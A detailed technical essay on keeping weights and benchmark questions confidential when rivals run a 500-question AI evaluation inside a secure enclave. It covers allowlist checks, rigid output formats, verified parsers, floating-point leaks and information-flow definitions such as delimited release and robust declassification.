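Sandboxes and channel policies restrict code while it runs, but the parties can also have a program inside the enclave inspect the secret code beforehand and report whether it obeys certain rules. Trask and colleagues describe a tool for this called syft-restrict. A model owner submits its inference code with the sensitive parts redacted. The tool checks that the redacted parts call only functions on an allowlist, such as the function that adds two tensors (arrays of numbers) in PyTorch, an open-source neural network library. The evaluator receives the visible code and an attestation that the hidden parts passed the check, then decides whether to approve the code. An evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

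Allowlist checking assumes that a trade secret lies in how the owner combines basic, public operations. Google's code for the pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite didn't fully fit this assumption because it contained proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. Some code therefore went without inspection or an allowlist check. The evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), knew this and accepted the setup. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that allowlist checking works for a commercial model.

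Approval by both parties doesn't confine code either. PySyft handles submission and approval in these evaluations, and its versions up to 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations such as file access, according to *PySyft server-side arbitrary Python execution after code approval*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws. Once someone approved the code, the server ran it inside its own process without proper isolation, so an attacker could take over the server. The Gemini pilot used a later version, 0.10.

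Deflection, described in *Practical and Efficient in-Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* (Liu, Wang and colleagues), checks secret code at a lower level. It addresses the case where a data owner would normally have to see a program before trusting it. *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of the design in detail. The program's owner compiles it with a special compiler, which inserts a safety check at every instruction that could break the rules. For example, before each instruction that writes to memory, a check confirms that the address lies inside the enclave. The compiler also lists every place that the program may jump to.

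The owner then sends the compiled program to the enclave, where a public verifier follows all the paths through it and confirms that no check is missing and that no jump can skip one. If anything is wrong, the verifier rejects the program. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the verifier examines what the compiler produced. Both parties can read the verifier, which has about 2,000 lines of code excluding libraries, and confirm by attestation that the enclave is running it.

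Liu and colleagues considered requiring a full mathematical proof with each program, but such proofs can be 1,000 times as long as the program. The checks they inserted slowed programs by 20% on average, or about 10% without those that detect suspiciously frequent interruptions by the operating system.

| | syft-restrict | Deflection |
|---|---|---|
| What stays hidden | The redacted parts of the source code | The whole program |
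| What the tool examines | The functions that the hidden parts call | The machine instructions |
| What must be true | Every function is on the allowlist | Every risky instruction has its safety check |
| What limits the result | The visible code, which both parties approve | A wrapper around the only exit, which can cap the number of bits |

The cap on output bits is the more useful feature for the 500-question test. Liu and colleagues give the example of a drug company that searches a hospital's records with a secret program. The hospital could allow out one bit, to show whether any suitable patients exist, or one byte, to give their number. A score from 0 to 500 needs nine bits. But Deflection doesn't check that the program computes the right answer, so those nine bits could contain anything.

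### From "calls no network function" to "discloses nothing"

Trask and colleagues argue that hidden code doesn't send data out of the enclave if it calls only functions that neither send data out nor write it somewhere that would. This is true of what the hidden code does by itself, provided that the allowlist is right and the tool finds every call.

Both conditions are hard to meet. A function that writes a log entry may be an exit if somebody outside can read the log. Python also lets a program choose a function by name while it runs, or build new code from text, so the tool has to reject code that uses those features or it will miss calls. On SGX, a single instruction can leak a secret without any function call, because code inside the enclave can write directly to the ordinary memory around it, which the host can read. Deflection therefore adds a check to every write.

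Even a perfect allowlist wouldn't show that the hidden code discloses nothing, because that code returns a value to the visible code, which sends a result out. For example, an evaluator's hidden marking function could ignore 499 of the answers and return 300 if the model got question 17 right and 299 if it got it wrong. This needs only a comparison, which any useful allowlist would permit. The visible code then releases the score exactly as agreed, and the evaluator learns whether the model got question 17 right, which it couldn't have learned from an honest score.

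The allowlist does prevent large-scale theft. Hidden inference code can't send 500 questions to the model owner if it can't open a connection, and a single score is too small to hold them. PySyft also lets the parties choose who receives the result. If only the evaluator receives it, the inference code can't use it to leak anything about the questions to the model owner, at least until the evaluator publishes the score. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff judged them. This didn't endanger the questions, which AVERI already had, but pages of text can hide far more information about the model than a score can.

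### Access control without information-flow control

Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own design, writing that their guarantee is "one of access control, not information-flow control". Access control determines which code may use which channel, while information-flow control follows secret data through a computation and restricts where anything derived from it can go. The Two-Way Confidential VM would accept the marking function that reports on question 17, because the function sends its result through a declared output to a permitted recipient. Thijsman and colleagues state that this kind of encoding doesn't violate their security model, even though the parties may not want it.

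MICA has the same limit, since it controls channels without tracking the data that passes through them. Ryoan's tags follow data from one module to the next, but they apply to a module's output as a whole. A score correctly computed from all 500 answers would carry the same tags as one that depends on a single answer.

Thijsman and colleagues propose, as future work, placing output-filter components between the code that produces a result and the directory from which the parties collect it. Data owners could supply these filters, which might check a result against fixed rules, remove private details, or run statistical tests for leaks. The manifest would list the filters and the attestation would cover them, so each party could confirm which ones were in place. In the 500-question test, such a filter could block anything except a whole number from 0 to 500. That would keep the weights and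 the questions from leaving in bulk, but it would let both the 299 and the 300 through.

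## Third view: permit only a rigid output format

On the third view, the parties should concentrate on the format of the record that leaves the enclave. If a filter passes only a whole number from 0 to 500, a recipient who reads one record learns at most which of the 501 possible records it is. That limit holds whatever code produced the number, so the parties can agree on it without reading the evaluator's program, even though the program may run to thousands of lines and no sandbox limits what it computes. They still have to read the code that checks and writes the record, but a simple record keeps that code short.

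### A grammar for the record

The record for the 500-question test fits in 68 bytes. The grammar below is in ABNF, a notation that internet standards use to define message formats. `%x00-FF` stands for any one byte from 0 to 255, a slash separates alternatives, and a semicolon starts a comment.

```
record         = version model-hash benchmark-hash result
version        = %x01
model-hash     = <the 32 bytes in the rule document>
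benchmark-hash = <the 32 bytes in the rule document>
result         = %x00 %x00-FF %x00    ; score 0-255, fail
               / %x01 %x00-8F %x00    ; score 256-399, fail
               / %x01 %x90-F4 %x01    ; score 400-500, pass
```

The score takes two bytes, so 237 becomes `00 ED` and 437 becomes `01 B5`. The fields have a fixed order and fixed lengths, and the grammar has no text, optional fields or spare bytes. The rule document fixes the first 65 bytes, so both parties know them before the run, and only the last three bytes can vary.

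The rule for `result` covers the score and the pass flag together. Its three lines allow 256, 144 and 101 scores, for a total of 501 records. If the grammar defined the flag separately as 0 or 1, it would also allow a score of 237 with a pass. This would double the number of records and give whichever program set the flag one more bit to signal with.

### Hidden messages in loose formats

Suppose the parties had agreed only that the record would be a JSON object with the right five keys. JSON is a text format that labels each value with a key, and the order of the keys has no meaning. Five keys can appear in 120 orders, so a program that writes the record could hide log2(120), or about 6.9 bits, in the order it picks. With a sixth key, even one whose value never changes, there would be 720 orders, which could hide log2(720), or about 9.5 bits. That is more than the score the parties meant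 to release, which can carry only log2(501), or about 9.0 bits. A reviewer who checked every value would find nothing wrong.

JSON leaves several other choices to the program that writes it:

| Choice | Example | What it can hide in a record with six keys |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the keys | score before version, or after | 9.5 bits |
| Spacing | one space or none in each gap between symbols | 24 bits, and more if spaces can repeat |
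| Form of a number | `237`, `237.0`, `2.37e2` | No fixed limit, since zeros can follow the decimal point |
| Duplicate keys | two entries named "score" | Anything that fits in the entry the reader ignores |

Duplicate keys can also cause a dispute. Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* that different programs may read different entries for the same key. If a record lists the score twice, as 237 and 437, the evaluator's software might read 237 and the model owner's software 437. Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) trace several serious flaws in commercial security gateways to similar misreadings in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*. In one Palo Alto Networks product, an attacker could bypass the login because two layers of software interpreted the same web address differently.

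Switching to a binary format doesn't necessarily help. CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON, can store the number 237 in one, two, four or eight bytes after a byte that gives the type and size, and the choice of length can hide two bits. CBOR also allows the entries of a map, its equivalent of a JSON object, to come in any order.

### Parse the input, discard it and write a new record

The filter can remove all these choices by never forwarding the bytes it receives. It parses them into the value they represent, checks that value, and writes a new record from the value alone.

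If p is the parser and s is the serialiser, which turns a value into bytes, the filter's output for an input b is s(p(b)). Two inputs that parse to the same value therefore produce the same output. If the evaluation code sent its score as JSON and hid a message in the spacing, the parser would discard the spacing and the message with it. A filter that only checked the JSON and passed it on unchanged would release the message.

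In the 500-question test, the evaluation code needs to give the filter only a two-byte score. The filter takes the hashes and the threshold from the rule document, so the evaluation code cannot influence them.

Programmers can still make mistakes in code this small. If they declare the record as a C structure with five fields, the compiler will typically add two unused bytes so that the score starts at an even address. Copying that structure straight to the output would release whatever those two bytes last held, possibly part of a secret. The filter should instead write each of the 68 bytes explicitly.

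### The two properties to prove

A canonical encoding gives each value exactly one valid string of bytes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) state two properties that a parser and serialiser need for this in *VUPER*, a framework that generates verified parsers for a format used in mobile phone networks:

- `p(s(a)) = a` for every value a: parsing a written value returns that value.
- `s(p(b)) = b` for every byte string b that the parser accepts: parsing a record and writing it again returns the same bytes.

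The first property implies non-ambiguity, meaning that two different values never share an encoding, so a recipient who parses the record gets the score that the filter wrote. The second implies non-malleability, meaning that the parser accepts only one encoding of each value. If it read two strings b and b′ as the same value a, both would equal s(a), so they would be the same string.

Ordinary JSON software can have the first property without the second. It writes 237 and reads back 237, but it also accepts `2.37e2` and rewrites it as `237`.

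If a filter always writes a new record, only its output needs to be non-malleable. Recipients can then confirm that the bytes they received are the only ones that can express this score. Non-malleability also matters for signatures, because an attacker could otherwise re-encode a signed message into bytes that the signer wouldn't recognise. *CBCL* (2026), which describes a language for messages between AI agents, uses a canonical form without optional spaces for signing and hashing.

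Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Ramananandro and colleagues extend these guarantees to bytes that follow the record. Ramananandro and colleagues' parser returns a value and the number of bytes it used, and their uniqueness proof covers only those bytes. Zhou and colleagues exclude trailing bits because those bits don't affect the decoded value. That is reasonable for a phone, but somebody could append the whole benchmark to a valid release record. Each recipient should also check that the whole message is exactly 68 bytes long.

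Optional extensions break non-malleability. Phone networks rely on them so that an old phone can skip fields introduced after it was made. But if an old system reads a newer message and writes it again, it drops the new fields and the bytes change. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to prove a weaker property for such messages, which requires only that the system can re-encode what it understood. The release record has no extensions, so if the parties want another field, they have to agree on a new version number and a new grammar.

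Programmers don't always implement a written standard strictly. Zhou and colleagues used their verified parser to test 11 others, including two from commercial phone chips, and found 20 types of inconsistency. Some parsers accepted values outside the permitted range. The same mistake in a release filter would let through a score of 60,000.

### What verified parser generators have achieved

EverParse, from Microsoft Research, produces parsers with machine-checked proofs that they are correct. An engineer describes the format in a language called 3D, which looks like C type definitions with conditions on the values. EverParse translates the description into F*, a programming language that supports proofs. It then checks the proofs and generates C code.

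In *EverParse*, a talk to internet standards engineers, Ramananandro lists the tool's guarantees about the code it generates. The code never reads outside its buffer or overflows an integer, and it accepts every valid message and rejects every invalid one. For some formats, the tool also proves non-ambiguity and non-malleability. When another program can change the input during parsing, EverParse can generate code that reads each byte at most once. This would matter if the evaluation code and the filter shared memory. Otherwise, the evaluation code could put a score of 237 in that memory for the check, then replace it before the filter read it again.

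Microsoft uses EverParse in Windows 10, Windows 11 and its Azure cloud, where code it generates checks every network packet that passes through the Hyper-V virtual switch. The engineers wrote 6,000 lines of specification, from which EverParse generated 30,000 lines of C. Checking the proofs took 82 seconds, and the new parsers added less than 2% to running time. Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022) report in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* that the parsers covered nearly 100 kinds of message in four protocols and replaced handwritten code in the Windows kernel. *Vest*, by Cai, Singh and colleagues, provides a similar framework for the Rust programming language.

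In 2025, Ramananandro and colleagues extended EverParse to CBOR. The CBOR standard defines a deterministic subset, which requires the shortest form of every integer and sorts the entries of each map by the bytes of their keys. They gave the first proof that this subset is non-malleable. They also built two tools:

- EverCBOR reads and writes any item in the deterministic subset, apart from floating-point numbers. It has 6,000 lines of specification and 26,000 lines of implementation and proofs, which take 10 minutes to check.
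- EverCDDL takes a description of one particular format, rejects it if it is ambiguous, and otherwise generates a verified parser and serialiser. It has 6,000 lines of specification and 23,000 lines of implementation and proofs, which take half an hour to check.

They tested the tools on COSE, a standard for signing CBOR messages. They proved that any message their program accepts as signed carries a valid signature under the given key. While building it, they found that the standard's formal description of the message format contradicted its English text in two places. Verification slowed the program only slightly. Signing an 896-byte message took 53.3 microseconds, of which the cryptography took 51.9. Project Everest's *Verified efficient parsing for binary data formats* still describes EverCDDL as experimental.

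CDDL, the language in which EverCDDL takes its descriptions, can express the release record in one line:

`record = [1, bstr .size 32, bstr .size 32, 0..500, bool]`

This version is looser than the 68-byte grammar in two ways. It doesn't tie the flag to the score, so it allows 1,002 records unless the filter checks the flag separately. A record's length also depends on the score, because deterministic CBOR uses one byte for numbers up to 23, two for numbers up to 255 and three for the rest of the range. A machine owner who saw only the encrypted record could work out from its length whether the score was above 255. The parties therefore need a fixed length as well as a canonical encoding.

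3D can make the valid values of one field depend on another field. Iammongkol and colleagues used this to express a set of access rules as a format. Their program puts a web request, the user's role and permissions, and up to eight rules into a 75-byte buffer. The EverParse parser accepts the buffer if and only if the rules allow the request. EverParse generates about 4,000 lines of verified C from their 245-line specification. Because the rules are data in the buffer, an administrator can edit them without a new proof. A release filter could likewise keep the pass threshold in its buffer with the score and the flag, so the parties could change the threshold from 400 to 380 without a new proof.

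For a record as small as this one, two engineers could probably check a handwritten filter by eye. Verified generation becomes more useful if the record grows, for example to include separate scores for 40 subjects. It also becomes more useful if the filter has to read complicated input from code that may be hostile, because a memory error in the filter could give that code control of the only output channel.

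### Why a decimal score is dangerous

A decimal field can leak secrets even if nobody cheats. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, examined the four general-purpose systems then publicly available for adding noise to results under differential privacy. Their programmers had generated the noise the way textbooks recommend, and all four were vulnerable to this kind of leak.

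The fault comes from how computers store decimals. A standard floating-point number has 64 bits, so it can represent only some of the real numbers, with gaps of varying size between them. The systems produced noise by taking the logarithm of a random number. After rounding, some representable results came up several times and others never did. Adding the true answer shifts this pattern, so a true answer of 0 and a true answer of 1 lead to different sets of possible outputs. In an example near 1.5, Mironov found that

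- an output of 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² was possible only if the true answer was 1
- an output of 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵² was possible only if the true answer was 0

Anyone who looked at the last few bits could tell the two answers apart, which the noise was meant to prevent. At the noise levels Mironov plotted, a single output ruled out one of the answers at least 35% of the time. Adding much more noise didn't solve the problem, and at a scale of a million the figure was still almost 40%.

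Mironov then used the flaw to copy a database from one of the systems, PINQ. He asked how many records began with each possible character. Each noisy reply ruled out about 40% of the wrong counts, so repeating the question soon left only the true count. He then extended each prefix that existed by one character and repeated the process. He recovered all 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries, and the system recorded that he had used almost none of the permitted privacy loss.

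Rounding the sum of the true answer and the noise fixes this, provided that the programmer also generates the noise carefully, because the same outputs are then possible whatever the true answer is. Rounding only the noise before adding it doesn't work. If the noise is always a multiple of 2⁻³² and two possible true answers differ by 2⁻³³, they can never produce the same output. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues showed in *Are We There Yet?* (2021) that a similar attack succeeds against Gaussian noise, including when it is used to protect the training data of deep learning models.

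The 500-question test adds no noise, but a decimal score could still reveal too much. Suppose the evaluation code gives partial credit and reports the average mark as a floating-point number. The last digits would depend on the exact marks for individual questions. A recipient who could narrow down the possible marks could check which combinations match those digits.

A filter that checked only the range would let cheating code send out almost 62 bits instead of 9, because there are nearly 2⁶² floating-point numbers between 0 and 1. It might not even enforce the range. Floating-point formats include a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero, and any test of whether it is below 0 or above 1 returns false. A filter that rejects scores only when one of those tests is true would pass this value, along with about 53 bits that the code can set freely.

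The parties can avoid all this by releasing only whole numbers. If they want partial credit, they can round the final total to hundredths of a mark and release the number of hundredths. That allows 50,001 scores, or 15.6 bits, so the extra precision gives dishonest code nearly seven more bits that it could use.

### Turning private text into counts

A language model's reading of a private document doesn't obviously fit into a fixed record. Google handles this with structured summarisation, in which a model inside an enclave sorts texts into categories and other code counts them. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe how the company applies it to Recorder, an app that transcribes audio on Pixel phones:

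1. The phones of users who have turned on a data-sharing setting encrypt some of their transcripts and upload them.
2. A Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters reads one transcript inside the enclave and assigns it to a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting.
3. The software resets the model's internal state, so nothing from one upload carries over to the next.
4. Separate code counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise. Only the noisy counts leave the enclave.

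Google's access policies don't fix the model's instructions, so its engineers can change the question as often as they like. The noise would hide one person's answer even if an engineer wrote a question to single that person out. Lagzdin and Ramage say this protection covers each user. Cheu and colleagues say more narrowly that it covers each upload, so someone whose phone uploads ten transcripts may get less protection.

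The categories must also come from a fixed list. Cheu and colleagues support counting either with a list set in advance or with category names taken from the data. For two rivals, taking names from the data would put text back into the record.

The same method could work for a benchmark with long written answers. A model in the enclave would mark each of the 500 answers right or wrong, and the evaluation code would count the right ones. Releasing the individual marks would disclose up to 500 bits, compared with about 9 for the count. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest something similar for Recorder, with a model in the enclave rating how accurate the app's summaries are.

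### Why a parser can't tell whether the score is true

A parser only compares bytes with a grammar, so a record that ends in `00 ED 00` is valid whether the model answered 237 questions correctly or answered 300 correctly and the evaluation code reported 237. The proofs about the parser hold in both cases.

Iammongkol and colleagues accept a similar limit. They prove that their code applies the access rules exactly, but they assume that the login program assigned the right role. If that program mistakenly gives a visitor the administrator role, the verified code lets the visitor in. The release filter similarly relies on the evaluation code to compute the right score. To check the score, the filter would have to mark the 500 answers itself, and the model owner would then have to review the marking code that the evaluator wanted to keep secret.

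## Fourth view: prove what the release code discloses

A verified parser guarantees the form of the record but not where the number in it came from. On the fourth view, the parties should agree on a mathematical statement of what the record may reveal about the weights and the questions, and accept release code only with a proof that it reveals nothing more. Each party can check the proof with a program on its own computer, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof.

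A proof covers every possible model and benchmark, not just the handful of cases an engineer thinks through when reading a filter. The parties also have less to agree on. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers mark every deliberate release as an expression in the program text and note that a programmer could declare these expressions in a separate interface. A model owner could read that short list and leave the rest of the evaluator's program to a checker inside the enclave.

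### Noninterference, and why a score breaks it

Noninterference means that changing the secrets never changes what an outsider sees. To state it exactly, label every variable in a program P as secret or public. A memory M gives each variable a value, and P(M) is the memory that P leaves behind if it starts from M. Write M₁ =L M₂ if two memories agree on all the public variables, though they may differ on the secret ones. Then P satisfies noninterference if

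`for all M₁ and M₂: if M₁ =L M₂, then P(M₁) =L P(M₂)`

Sabelfeld and Myers apply the condition only when both runs finish, so it does not cover anything an outsider could learn from a program that never stops.

No useful evaluation can satisfy this. Replacing a model that answers 237 questions correctly with one that answers 300 on the same benchmark changes only a secret input, yet the public score changes too. A filter that always wrote 0 would pass the test, but its output would carry no information. The threshold and the two hashes are not a problem, because both parties already know them and can treat them as public inputs.

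### Delimited release

Sabelfeld and Myers weaken noninterference just enough to let an agreed value out. They call the expression for that value an escape hatch. If e is the escape hatch, P satisfies delimited release if

`for all M₁ and M₂: if M₁ =L M₂ and e(M₁) = e(M₂), then P(M₁) =L P(M₂)`

If there are several escape hatches, the condition applies to pairs of memories that agree on all of them.

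Suppose the release code for the 500-question test starts with 500 secret marks, each 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, and the agreed expression is their sum. In two runs, the model gets 237 questions right, but not the same 237. The public inputs and the sums are the same in both runs, so the definition requires the two records to be identical, and nobody can tell from the record which questions the model got right. If the sums differ, the definition doesn't restrict the records, because the parties agreed to reveal the sum.

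The property has to hold for both the evaluator and the model owner, because each wants to learn the other's secret. The questions count as known and the weights as secret when the evaluator is the observer, and the reverse when the model owner is. The full definition covers both cases by requiring the condition at every security level, where a level determines which variables an observer can see.

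Delimited release limits what an outsider can learn, but it doesn't guarantee that the score is correct. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that releasing e and releasing f(e) are equivalent policies if f is reversible. A filter that reported 500 minus the score would therefore satisfy the definition, and so would the filter that always writes 0. The parties need a separate proof that the score field equals the sum.

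The definition also does not account for how hard a calculation is to undo. Sabelfeld and Sands give a program that releases the hash of a password and then, if no other password has that hash, the password itself. Delimited release accepts this program because, in principle, the hash already identified the password. Parties who want to publish a hash of each short question should therefore write the hashes into the rule document as constants. If they made the hashes escape hatches instead, the definition might permit code that prints the questions.

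### A laundered score

The best-known attack on deliberate release uses a payroll. An honest program releases the average of n secret salaries:

```
avg := declassify((h1 + ... + hn) / n)
```

The word `declassify` marks the release and has no other effect when the program runs. Sabelfeld and Myers then add a line that overwrites every salary with the salary of employee i:

```
h1 := hi; ... ; hn := hi
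avg := declassify((h1 + ... + hn) / n)
```

This program reveals one salary by averaging n copies of it. Sabelfeld and Myers call this laundering, because the secret leaves through a release the policy allows. A reviewer who searched the program for releases would find only the permitted average.

Delimited release excludes the attack. If two employees earn 2 and 3 in one memory and 3 and 2 in another, the average is 2.5 in both, so delimited release requires the program to give the same output for both memories. A program that copies the first employee's salary fails this requirement because it outputs 2 from one memory and 3 from the other.

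Dishonest release code could do the same to the 500-question test:

```
m1 := m17; ... ; m500 := m17
score := declassify(m1 + ... + m500)
```

The score is now 500 if the model got question 17 right and 0 if it got it wrong. Two runs can start with the same sum, 237 correct marks, even though only one of them has question 17 marked correct. The program outputs 500 in that run and 0 in the other.

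This argument works because the definition evaluates the expression in the starting memory, before the program has changed anything. But Lux and Mantel (2009) compared approaches with similar notation and found significant differences in meaning, including whether an expression refers to the values at the start or at the moment of release. If it refers to the values at the moment of release, the definition would permit the attack, because by then the sum really is 500 or 0 and the program outputs it correctly.

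Laundering can leak more when it is repeated in a loop. Suppose the parties had agreed to release only the pass flag, which shows whether the score is at least 400. Code adapted from Sabelfeld and Myers's electronic wallet example could change the threshold to 256, check whether the score is at least that high, subtract 256 from the score if it is, and repeat with 128, 64 and so on down to 1. These nine comparisons reveal the whole score. Delimited release evaluates the agreed expression, "score at least 400", on the original numbers. The expression is false for both 237 and 238, so a program that gives different outputs for these two scores violates delimited release.

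The starting memory also determines how much of the evaluation a proof can cover. If the proof began before the model answered anything, all 500 marks would still be blank. Their sum would be the same in every run, so even honest code would violate the definition. The parties could write the agreed expression in terms of the weights and the questions, but the policy would then contain the entire calculation of the score. Alternatively, they could start the proof once the marks exist, but the proof would then omit the marking function, where a dishonest author could still hide a message.

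### Gradual release and robust declassification

Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Gradual Release*, define security by what an attacker knows. Knowledge here means a set of possibilities. Jia, in *Information Flow Type Systems*, a set of lecture notes, writes it as the set of all starting memories that match the real one on public variables and would have produced the same observations. As the attacker learns more, the set shrinks. If K(t) is the set after observations t, gradual release requires that

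`K(t followed by o) = K(t), unless o comes from a declassify statement`

When the record for a score of 237 appears, the attacker can discard every starting memory whose marks don't add up to 237. The set of remaining memories must not shrink again until the next deliberate release. If the program later wrote "question 17 failed" to a public log, that ordinary statement would shrink the set and break the rule.

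Gradual release doesn't restrict how much a `declassify` statement reveals. The laundered score satisfies it because the overwriting happens where the attacker can't see it, and the attacker learns about question 17 only at the permitted statement. Delimited release limits what a program releases but not where. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a program that contains `declassify(h * h)` in a branch that never runs, but publishes `h * h` through an ordinary assignment. Delimited release accepts this program because it treats an expression as released if a `declassify` of it appears anywhere in the program text. Askarov and Sabelfeld later combined control over what a program releases with control over where it releases it, in *Localized Delimited Release*.

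Neither property deals with an attacker who interferes. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, model interference by leaving holes in a program, which the attacker fills with code that can change untrusted variables. Let P[a] be the program with attack a in its holes, and let ≈ mean that the attacker sees the same thing throughout two runs. Leaving aside runs that never finish, the program is robust if

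`for all M₁, M₂, a and b: if P[a](M₁) ≈ P[a](M₂), then P[b](M₁) ≈ P[b](M₂)`

If an attacker can't tell two sets of secrets apart with one attack, no other attack may let them do so. Doing nothing counts as an attack, so someone who interferes learns no more than someone who only watches.

Release code might let the machine's owner choose a number n, then publish how many of the first n questions the model got right. Delimited release permits this if the agreed expression is the sum of the first n marks. But an owner who can choose between n = 16 and n = 17 controls whether the published count depends on question 17. Two models that differ only on that question get the same count with n = 16 and different counts with n = 17, so the program isn't robust.

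The property would forbid the test if applied strictly between rivals, because the evaluator is a potential attacker to the model owner and the evaluator's questions decide what the score reveals about the model. Myers and colleagues found their definition too strict for many systems and added endorsement, a statement that treats untrusted data as trusted from that point on. The program could endorse the benchmark after the loader has matched the benchmark's hash to the rule document. A matching hash doesn't show that the evaluator chose the questions innocently, and the model owner accepts that risk by signing.

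### The what, where, when and who of a release

Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies by these four questions. The table gives an answer to each for the 500-question test.

| Question | Rule for the test | Property that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| What may come out? | The number of correct answers | Delimited release |
| Where in the program? | At one statement in the filter | Gradual release |
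| When? | Once, after the program has marked all 500 answers | Conditional or dynamic release policies |
| Who can influence it? | Neither the machine's owner nor anyone else outside the enclave | Robust declassification |

A policy that answers only one of these questions can fail on another. Suppose the evaluator may ask for either a biology score or a chemistry score, but not both. Sabelfeld and Myers concede that delimited release can't express this rule. Both scores would have to be listed as escape hatches, and the definition assumes that the program releases every escape hatch.

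### How a type system checks a filter

Nobody can establish these properties by running the program, because they concern every possible pair of runs. A type system works from the program's text instead. It gives each variable a label and applies a rule to each statement, and its designers prove that every program that obeys the rules has the property. Sabelfeld and Myers's system comes down to four rules:

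- A value is secret if it comes from any secret variable, unless the program declassifies it.
- A program can't assign a secret value to a public variable.
- Inside a branch that depends on a secret, a program can't assign anything to a public variable, because the assignment would show which branch ran.
- A program can't change a variable and later use it in a `declassify` expression.

This short filter obeys all four:

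```
1  score := declassify(m1 + ... + m500)
2  if score >= threshold then pass := 1 else pass := 0
3  record := (version, model_hash, benchmark_hash, score, pass)
```

| Line | Labels | Why the line passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m1 to m500 secret, score public | The release makes the sum public, and no earlier line changed a mark |
| 2 | score, threshold and pass public | The branch depends only on public values, so it may set a public variable |
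| 3 | All six variables public | No secret value enters the record |

The checker rejects the laundered version, although its overwriting line looks harmless by itself because it copies secrets into variables that are also secret. The checker records which variables each statement changes (the set U) and which it declassifies (the set D). When one statement follows another, U for the earlier statement and D for the later one must have no variable in common. Here both sets contain all 500 marks.

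The third rule catches a leak that a human reader could easily miss:

```
if m17 = 1 then version := 1 else version := 2
```

This line never copies m17 anywhere, yet anyone who reads the version number learns its value.

Myers and colleagues enforce robust declassification by adding a second label to each variable, trusted or untrusted. A program may declassify only trusted data, and untrusted data must not affect whether the program reaches the `declassify` statement. The program that published the first n marks breaks these rules because n, which comes from the machine's owner, is untrusted.

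Type systems also reject some safe programs. Sabelfeld and Myers mention one that replaces a secret number with its parity (whether it is odd or even) and then releases the result. This reveals less than the policy permits, but the type system rejects the program because it changes the variable before declassifying it. Similarly, a filter that sorted the marks before adding them up would fail, although sorting can't affect the total. This is a minor problem for a three-line filter but would be a much bigger one in the evaluation code.

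### Languages designed for enclaves

The definitions so far assume that an attacker can see public variables but not secret ones. An enclave's host, however, can read all memory outside the enclave, including secret variables, but can't read even a public variable inside until the program sends it out. The host also decides when to call the enclave and with what inputs. Several groups have adapted type systems to these conditions.

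| System | What it covers | What its designers prove | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPE (2016) | A small formal language | Confidentiality policies, including delimited release and erasure | Can corrupt all code outside the enclave and, in some circumstances, code inside |
| DFLATE (2019) | A formal language for several machines | Strong noninterference for secrets, a weaker form for integrity | A host that can drop or reorder messages |
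| JE (2021) | The core of a Java extension | Robustness | Controls the inputs to the enclave, and the order and number of calls |
| SIR and SIREN (2026) | Models of LLVM code | Gradual release for SIR, noninterference for SIREN | Reads public memory (SIR) or all of the host's memory (SIREN) |

*Automatic Enforcement of Expressive Security Policies using Enclaves* (Gollamudi and Chong, 2016) introduced IMPE, a language with enclaves, and a translation into it from a language without them. The programmer labels the secrets, and the translation determines which parts of the program belong in an enclave. IMPE's policies include delimited release, which offers a way to exclude the laundered score.

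DFLATE deals with applications spread over several machines. Its integrity guarantee is weaker than its secrecy guarantee, because a host can always withhold or reorder messages. It still ensures that an attacker hasn't influenced the contents of any trusted message that arrives.

In *Language Support for Secure Software Development with Enclaves*, Oak, Ahmadian and colleagues give the most detailed account of an interfering host. In JE, programmers mark the classes that go into the enclave, the secret fields, and the "gateway" functions that the host may call. Oak and colleagues distinguish three attackers: one who only watches, one who changes the inputs to the gateway functions, and a stronger one who also calls those functions in any order and any number of times.

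One of their examples releases a secret only after a date in 2025, but it takes the current date from the host, so the host can trigger the release early by passing in a later date. JE rejects the program because an untrusted value determines whether the release happens. The parties to an evaluation could make the same mistake in code that holds back a score until an agreed day.

Another example has two gateway functions. One sets a flag, and the other releases one secret if the flag is set and a different secret if it isn't. The programmer meant the host to set the flag first. A host that skips this step gets the secret that should have stayed inside. To prevent such attacks, JE treats variables shared between gateways as untrusted, and requires every possible run of the program outside the enclave to call every gateway that declassifies something. Many programs can't meet that condition,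 so Oak and colleagues suggest moving the whole sequence into the enclave behind a single gateway. That would suit the 500-question test, where the host has no reason to call the marking code and the filter separately. But Oak and colleagues exclude attacks in which the host destroys the enclave, so their proof doesn't rule out an owner restarting the enclave to repeat the test.

Oak and colleagues also found a problem that arises only because the host can't see inside the enclave. For example, a function might declassify a secret into a public variable, then return either that variable or the number 7, depending on the host's input. This function is robust under Myers and colleagues' definition, which assumes the attacker sees the public variable as soon as it changes. In an enclave, the host sees only what the function returns, so the host's input decides whether the secret gets out. Oak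 and colleagues call this delayed declassification. Their type system flags each declassified value and follows it until it leaves the enclave. Their prototype takes a simpler approach and allows `declassify` only in the statement that returns a result.

JE proves only that a host gains nothing by interfering, so a robust program can still leak. If the code inside the enclave launders the score, a host learns about question 17 just by watching and learns no more by interfering.

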